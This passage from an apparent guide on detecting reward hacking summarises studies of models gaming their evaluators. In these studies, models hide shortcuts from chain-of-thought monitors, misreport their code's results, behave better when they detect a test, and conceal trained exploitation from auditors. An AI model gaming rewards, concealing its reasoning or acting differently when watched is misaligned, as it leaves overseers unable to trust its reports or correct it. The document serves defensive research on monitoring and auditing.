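Sea lampreys came to communicate reliably in a different way. Their larvae live in streams and release a compound that guides migrating adults to good spawning habitat. Mature males release the same compound to attract females. A female looking for a mate could therefore waste time on larvae, and she has only a few days to a week to spawn before she dies. Larvae also release a second compound, but males release very little of it. Earlier experiments showed that spawning females ignore the first compound if it comes with at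 least as much of the second.

Fissette and colleagues tested whether females make this distinction earlier, while still migrating. They released tagged females about 250 metres downstream of an island that splits a river, and added odours to one or both channels. The females followed both a mixture typical of males (100 parts attractant to one part of the second compound) and one typical of larvae (one part to ten). When each channel had a different one of these mixtures, the females showed no clear preference, but only 31 of 140 entered either channel, so the test could have missed a modest preference. The females preferred the larvae's full natural odour to the males', probably because of its other ingredients.

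The males' odour probably does migrating females little harm, since it also leads them to spawning streams. Females therefore changed their response only at the stage when confusing males with larvae would harm them. A developer can be just as selective. People usually share reward models' preference for lists, so the developer doesn't need to remove it everywhere. Adding labelled examples from the kinds of answer where people dislike lists would be enough.

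### When the agent adapts to a changed evaluator

Evaluators also change for reasons unrelated to exploitation, such as when a developer switches to a newer model judge. German cockroaches went through a comparable change. The male secretes a sugary gift on his back, and the female climbs on to eat it, which puts her in position to mate. McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues blocked the glands that secrete the gift with glue, and the share of males that mated fell from 100% to 10% (*Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches*, 2022). The gift has little food value. Starved females with access to it lived 15.0 days on average, compared with 13.2 days for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

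Pest controllers put glucose in poison baits, and some cockroach populations evolved a distaste for it. In *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) found that this distaste also disrupts mating. Males offer females a sugary gift during courtship, and the female's saliva turns its sugars into glucose within seconds. A glucose-averse female then stops eating and often leaves before the male can grasp her. When the researchers added fructose, which these females like, to the gifts of ordinary males, the females ate for longer and mated more often.

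Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023), in *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, found that males of the glucose-averse strain offer a gift with a fifth as much glucose as that of ordinary males and 2.5 times as much maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down slowly. They also grasp the female sooner, within about 2.2 seconds compared with 3.3 to 3.9 for ordinary males. The glucose-averse males mated about as successfully with glucose-averse females as with ordinary ones.

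After the females' taste changed, males found another way to exploit the same liking for sugar, and the gift became no more informative. The evidence comes from two laboratory strains, one collected in 1947 and the other in 1989, which may differ for other reasons. Crossing the strains showed that the males' new traits are not linked to the gene for glucose aversion. This fits the idea that the traits evolved in response to the females but doesn't prove it.

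A developer who replaces a judge should therefore expect the agent to adapt to the new one, and should repeat the audit of exposure.

### Learning from contaminated examples

Retraining is risky if the examples are already contaminated. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem used this risk to explain why birds that reject cuckoo eggs may still accept cuckoo chicks. If a bird learns what its young look like from its first brood, and that brood is a lone cuckoo chick, it will take cuckoos for its own and later reject its real young. Eggs are safer to learn from because the bird's own eggs usually lie beside the cuckoo's.

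Learning to recognize its chicks from its first brood usually does a bird more harm than good. Let p be the share of broods that cuckoos take over. In any later brood, learning helps if the first brood was the bird's own and the later one is a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − p)p. It does harm if the first was a cuckoo and the later one is the bird's own, which has probability p(1 − p). These probabilities are equal however common cuckoos are, so learning is worthwhile only if rejecting a cuckoo chick saves more than a whole brood is worth. It seldom does, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the brood and the bird can save only its remaining time and effort.

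In 2003 Naomi Langmore and colleagues found that some host birds do reject cuckoo chicks. To reject them, a host needs a standard that doesn't come from a first brood with a cuckoo in it. An evaluator trained on an agent's outputs also needs a standard independent of those outputs.

### Alignment tampering

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how a language model's own outputs can bias its evaluator. Raters who compare the model's answers record which one is better but not why. If the better answers also tend to promote a brand, the reward model trained on those comparisons may learn to score promotion highly. This can happen without the agent planning to influence its training or knowing that it does.

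To test this, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

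The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings favored answers containing the word "AI", a bias GPT-4.1 itself did not have. Given pairs of answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model gave the higher score to the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. The average advantage for answers with "AI" was 0.61 points, enough for the reward model to predict that they would be preferred 65% of the time over otherwise equal answers.

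Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling with 16 samples raised it from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues repeated the sampling experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and statements in favour of the model's own survival. All nine became more common.

The trigger phrase was not essential. In another version, the agent mentioned "AI" in 45.4% of its answers, whatever the prompt. If an answer with the word always beat one without it, best-of-n would pick one with the word unless all n answers lacked it, so the share of picked answers containing "AI" would be 1 − (1 − 0.454)ⁿ. The measured shares came close to this limit.

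| Answers sampled (n) | Share with "AI", measured | Share if such answers always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models trained elsewhere, all of which gave higher scores to answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling still made the word more common because the agent's better answers contained it. Approval rose with true quality, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense, and even a perfect judge of quality would have made the same choices. The remedy has to include changing the agent's outputs so that some good answers lack the unwanted feature.

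Tampered data can also affect an agent that has no such habit. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the tampered preferences and used them to train two ordinary models. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much less than in the original agent. In a separate test, when they mixed tampered pairs into ordinary preference data at 5% of the total, best-of-n sampling increased use of the word about as much as with the fully tampered dataset.

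Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word "AI" to quality, and whether ordinary training creates such links is an open question. But even a weak link can matter. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, 16 samples still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

### What repeated retraining achieved

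Hahm and colleagues then tried iterated feedback training. In each round they took the best-performing agent so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on the combined data and used it to retrain the original agent from the start.

Rounds two and three made little difference. In round four the word spread more slowly, and in round five it spread far less. But the answers also improved more slowly in round five, as measured by how often GPT-4.1 preferred them to the original agent's.

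The delay occurred because nearly every answer contained "AI" by the end of the first round, so in most new pairs both answers did. The reward model can learn about other differences in quality from these pairs, but they provide no evidence about the word and only dilute the misleading pairs. If none of the new pairs differed in the word, the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer contained it would fall from 41% in round one to about 14% in round five. Among the pairs that did differ, the answer with "AI" would still be preferred 99.7% of the time.

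To correct this directly, a developer needs pairs in which the answer without the word wins. In the first round, the answer with the word won in about 2,110 pairs and lost in 6. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they contained the word would need about 2,100 more pairs of the second kind to stop favoring it. A real reward model also scores the quality of the answers, so it might need fewer. GPT-4.1 could have supplied the labels, given its preferences in the matched pairs, but Hahm and colleagues did not try this.

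The experiments included three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the word "AI" spread to every answer. InfoRM is designed to discard information that isn't needed to predict preferences, and RRM adds rearranged training examples to separate relevant differences from incidental ones. InfoRM and RRM limited the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, respectively, but agents trained with them beat the original agent only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for WARM. This trade-off comes partly from the set-up, because the original agent's answers without "AI" were mostly poor. A reward model that discouraged the word therefore also discouraged most of the agent's good answers.

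A method for detecting the problem was also unreliable. It sampled 512 answers to a prompt and looked for two separate clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered agent and only 2 for an ordinary one. But when Hahm and colleagues used it to identify prompts containing the trigger, its false-positive rate was 56%.

Targeted examples don't fully solve the problem either. The extra pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used only modestly reduced reward models' disagreement with people, and they covered only biases the team already knew about. In adversarial training, a second model searches for bad answers that the evaluator scores highly, and the developer trains the evaluator to reject them. The sneaky prover in a prover–verifier game performs this search. It can find exploits before the agent does, but someone still has to establish that the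 answers are bad. If the evaluator labels them itself, the search will miss every error the evaluator can't recognise.

### When to collect new labels, and on which outputs

These results suggest a procedure, although nobody has tested all its parts together. The developer should collect labels before an exploit takes over, while the agent still produces good answers both with and without the suspect feature. The audit of exposure gives a rough estimate of when exploitation will start. If the most exposed pattern would earn two undeserved rewards per step, the formula from Lyu and colleagues' runs predicts that exploitation would start at about step 138, or about step 86 at the pace of their fastest runs. The first new labels should therefore be ready well before step 86. Because the formula comes from one small agent, the developer should also collect labels whenever a feature becomes much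 more common or approval rises without a matching rise in checked quality.

Labels on the current agent's answers are necessary because the evaluator has to score those answers next. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents showed that training can go wrong when all the comparisons come from the start. But Hahm and colleagues' results show that labels on only the newest answers aren't enough.

| Pair of answers to label | What the labels can reveal |
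|---|---|
| Two typical answers from the current agent | Which differences in quality remain |
| The highest-scoring of many answers and a typical one | Whether the highest scores are deserved |
| One from the current agent and one from an earlier version or another model | Whether a feature that all the current answers share has any value |
| Two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature | What that feature is worth by itself |

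The last two kinds matter most once a feature appears in nearly every answer. The new pairs should be added to the old ones, because a reward model trained only on the latest exploits may become vulnerable to earlier ones again.

### Who should label, and what to keep clean

The labels should not come from the model judge that supplies the reward, because they would repeat its mistakes. For answers that are hard to check, the developer needs raters who have already proved accurate on questions with known answers. They shouldn't see the current reward model's score, which could anchor their judgement. Some raters should be new in each round, because people who have read hundreds of the agent's answers may have grown used to its style.

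Raters can also record why they preferred an answer, which ordinary comparisons leave out. If many of them say they chose an answer for its accuracy and found its product recommendation irrelevant, the developer knows to write matched pairs that differ only in the recommendation. These reasons can't replace the matched pairs, because people don't notice all of their own biases.

The developer also needs a clean reference set, made before training starts and never used to train an evaluator. Its answers should come from people or from models other than the agent, and someone should verify them independently. It should include good answers without the suspect features and bad answers with them. Otherwise an evaluator that rewards those features could still score well on it. A larger set also makes the measured error rates more precise. With 400 wrong answers, a developer can measure a false-positive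 rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, and with 100, to within about six.

When a developer keeps choosing the best of many evaluators on the same reference set, the choice gradually favours evaluators that happen to suit that set. The developer can hold back part of the set for a final check. Exploits found during training belong in a separate collection, so that scores on the original set stay comparable between rounds.

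A new evaluator should replace the old one only if it accepts fewer of the new exploits, accepts no more of the old ones, and doesn't reject more correct answers in any category. The developer should then restart the agent from a version saved before the exploit spread. An agent that has used one exploit for hundreds of training steps may have stopped producing anything else, and training can reinforce only what it still produces. If no saved version gives good answers without the exploit, the developer has to fine-tune the agent on examples of such answers first.

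## Detecting exploitation during training

An agent may learn to exploit even a newly retrained evaluator, so a developer has to watch for exploitation during training. The developer can't detect it from the reward, which rises whether the answers improve or only look better. Detecting it requires other measures that stay reliable as the agent changes, and a distinction from biology helps predict which ones will.

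### Signals and cues

Biologists call an informative feature a signal if it evolved to influence receivers, and a cue if it did not. A mouse's rustling attracts owls, and the carbon dioxide in a person's breath attracts mosquitoes. Both are cues, so selection has not exaggerated them to attract these animals.

When a developer adds a measure to the reward, training favours anything that raises it, including tricks. Similarly, the larval odour of sea lampreys was a cue that became a signal when males used one of its compounds to attract females. If the developer keeps the measure out of the reward, training changes it only as a side effect, so it stays more informative.

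A monitor kept out of the reward can still slowly lose value if a developer uses it to discard training runs, because the exploitation that remains is the kind it misses. Suppose half of the developer's runs lead to exploitation, and the developer discards every run the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and never flags a good one, a sixth of the remaining runs still involve exploitation, none of which the monitor detects. But it loses value much more slowly than it would as part of the reward, because discarding a run is a single decision, whereas a reward acts on every answer in training.

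### When a penalty reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help evaluators detect exploitation. An agent may write that it will hard-code a result because the tests don't check for that. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and urge developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

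Monitoring a model's written reasoning for shortcuts can become less reliable if training penalises that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

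If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the agent was taking more shortcuts than before. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without access to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

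Reasoning can also become less informative without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that written reasoning may leave out what actually led to an answer. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports on two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can improve the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI's researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

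Developers may not notice that a model has such control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) says that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Developers should therefore read the reasoning but keep it out of the reward, and treat the lack of suspicious remarks in it as only weak evidence that the agent is behaving well.

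### Tracking a trusted measure beside the reward

The developer first sets aside a trusted measure of quality that isn't used to compute the reward. For questions with known answers, this can be a hidden answer key, like the one Zhou used to audit a model judge. For other tasks, it can be a panel of raters who have proved accurate on questions with known answers. At regular intervals, the developer applies this measure to a few hundred of the agent's answers and records the evaluator's verdicts on the same answers.

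The sample should include training questions as well as new ones. Agents can memorise wrong answers to training questions, as Yue and Vance's agents did, and new questions alone would miss these errors.

The table uses invented figures to show what a developer might see. In every row, the evaluator rejects 10% of correct answers.

| Invented case | Approval | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Wrong and accepted, share of all answers |
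|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Real improvement, all kinds of mistake | 76% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Real improvement, obvious mistakes only | 80% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Exploitation | 76% | 60% | 55% | 22% |
| Some of both | 76% | 70% | 43% | 13% |

Three of the cases end with 76% approval, so the reward alone can't distinguish them. Accuracy identifies pure exploitation, but in the last row it rises by ten points while the agent is also learning to mislead the evaluator.

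The false-positive rate detects this mixed case but can also raise a false alarm. If the agent stops making obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain are the ones the evaluator tends to miss. The false-positive rate then doubles, as in the third row, even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. The last column avoids this problem by showing accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers. It stays at 8% when the agent fixes only obvious mistakes and rises to 13% in the mixed case.

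### Deciding in advance when to stop

The developer should decide before training how large a rise will stop the run. Otherwise a bad result is easy to set aside while the reward is still climbing, as OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose that 8% of answers are wrong but accepted at the start, and the developer stops the run if a check of 400 fresh answers shows a rise of three percentage points. Even if the true rate stays at 8%, about 2% of checks would show such a rise, so a run with 50 checks would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping only after two such results in a row reduces that chance to about 2%, but the run then continues for one more interval before it stops.

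The interval between checks should be short. In CHERRL, where Wang and colleagues gave agents a bonus for a chosen feature, most exploited features became at least 40% more common within 100 steps after exploitation began. Checking every ten or twenty steps would leave time to act.

CHERRL also shows how much the choice of limits matters. Wang and colleagues dated the onset with 12 pairs of limits, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 points for the average bonus and from 15% to 30% for the feature's share of top-scoring answers. For self-praise on health questions, all 12 pairs put the onset between steps 460 and 466. For the fixed layout, which spread slowly, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. Catching slow exploitation early therefore requires low limits, and larger samples to avoid false alarms.

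### Reading samples and searching the logs

Numbers can show that the evaluator is accepting more wrong answers, but someone has to read the answers to find out why. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with a suspected shortcut, counting how often it appears at widely spaced points in training, and then looking more closely at the period when it became common. Good evidence includes answers from before, during and after the rise, because someone who reads only the latest answers may mistake the shortcut for part of the agent's normal style.

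Wang and colleagues built an agent that automates this search. It sees the training prompts, the answers, the rubrics and the total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can sample answers from any step, run calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which exploitation occurred.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range across limits) | Log-reading agent's estimate | Error in steps |
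|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |

The errors total 120 steps, an average of 20 per run, mostly from the slowly spreading layout. Four of the six estimates fall within the range of plausible dates, and the other two miss it by five and six steps. A general coding agent using the same model made errors totalling 198 steps, so the specialised tools and procedure probably helped. The search costs about five cents per run.

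Simpler monitors did much worse. They read the reasoning and answers from 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, and judged each step separately. They missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and seeing the scores didn't help. A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all answers.

The log-reading agent searched complete logs after training ended, so the test doesn't show how soon it would have raised an alarm during a run. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test also doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent dated exploits more reliably than it explained them. For example, it described the blessing phrases as padding with "meta-commentary." A developer should therefore read the answers before changing the evaluator. In an earlier trial with a different underlying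 model, the agent compared little more than the beginning and end of a run, and it put the start of an exploit at step 631 when the exploit had begun around step 116.

Human readers can make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating, and at first suspecting that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Anyone reading samples should therefore check the work itself and not rely on the agent's description of it.

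### Auditing a model trained to exploit its evaluator

Searching for a repeated feature works best when the agent has a few fixed habits. An agent that has learned to do whatever it believes reward models like could show many different features, each only rarely. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained such an agent to see whether auditors could find out what it was doing.

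The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalise advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

The agent also learned to exploit the five held-out biases, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It even exploited new biases described in a news article in its prompt. It did this more often than it followed the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, described in similar articles, so it had not simply become more suggestible. These effects were much weaker when the team skipped the invented documents.

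This is a problem for an audit of exposure, which counts what the agent does before training, because an agent like this could start exploiting a bias after reading about it, without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Real agents could learn about real biases from published research, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would teach them to act on that knowledge.

Four teams then audited the agent without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. To succeed, a team had to explain that the agent was exploiting biases it had learned about, and identify more than 90% of them.

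| Team's access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data | Features inside the model | 1.5 |
| Model and training data | Features inside the model, and replies that the team had begun | 31 |
| Model and training data, but no feature analysis | Replies that the team had begun, then a keyword search | 10 |
| Conversation only | Not discovered | More than 70 |

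Two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Another effective technique was to write the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I should remember not to mention," and let the agent finish it. In later tests, 11% of the agent's completions of one such opening mentioned reward models or training on human feedback.

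Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any particular technique. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could also have located these documents. Real exploitation may involve no such documents, because an agent can pick up a habit from rewards alone. The techniques also can't be ranked reliably from these results, because there were only four teams and they differed in size.

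Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of reinforcement learning. Exploitation again spread to the held-out biases. But after the agent was trained to conceal the exploitation, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner wrote the start of its replies or already knew the biases. Marks and colleagues had also got their agent to reveal information by having it write the user's side of a conversation or describe the assistant in the third person. Neither method worked on the new agent.

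Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active when the agent exploited several biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The feature was also active on ordinary technical text, and they ran no blind audit, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised its significance. Because questioning an agent is a poor way to rule out exploitation, developers should keep the training data and reward logs, which outside auditors often lack, and make them easy to search.

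### When the trusted measure fails

An agent may behave well only when it recognises a test. In the experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one task, but they are still a good reason to make the reserved questions look just like training questions and mix the two together.

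The trusted measure can also share the evaluator's bias. One of the CHERRL agents earned a bonus for self-praise while learning to follow instructions. Its score on a strict test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a model judge, the self-praising agent scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the agent trained without the bonus. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would therefore have chosen the agent that was worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features that the agents had learned to exploit.

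In the invented example, exploitation raised the share of answers that were wrong but accepted from 8% to 22%. Suppose the trusted raters catch all the original mistakes but mark most of the new ones as correct, and these mislabeled answers make up 12% of all answers. The developer would then measure an accuracy of 72% instead of the true 60%, and a wrong-but-accepted share of 10% instead of 22%. That share is only two points above its starting value, which is too small a rise to make the developer stop the run.

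To guard against this, the developer can test the trusted measure for bias in the same way it tests the evaluator, with matched pairs and answers known to be wrong. The developer can also use a second measure that works differently, such as running the code or waiting for real outcomes, and investigate if the two disagree. Finally, an expert can spend much longer than usual on a few answers that both the evaluator and the trusted raters accepted. In the example, 18% of these answers are wrong, so a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong answer about 98% of the time, though the expert would still have to recognise it as wrong.
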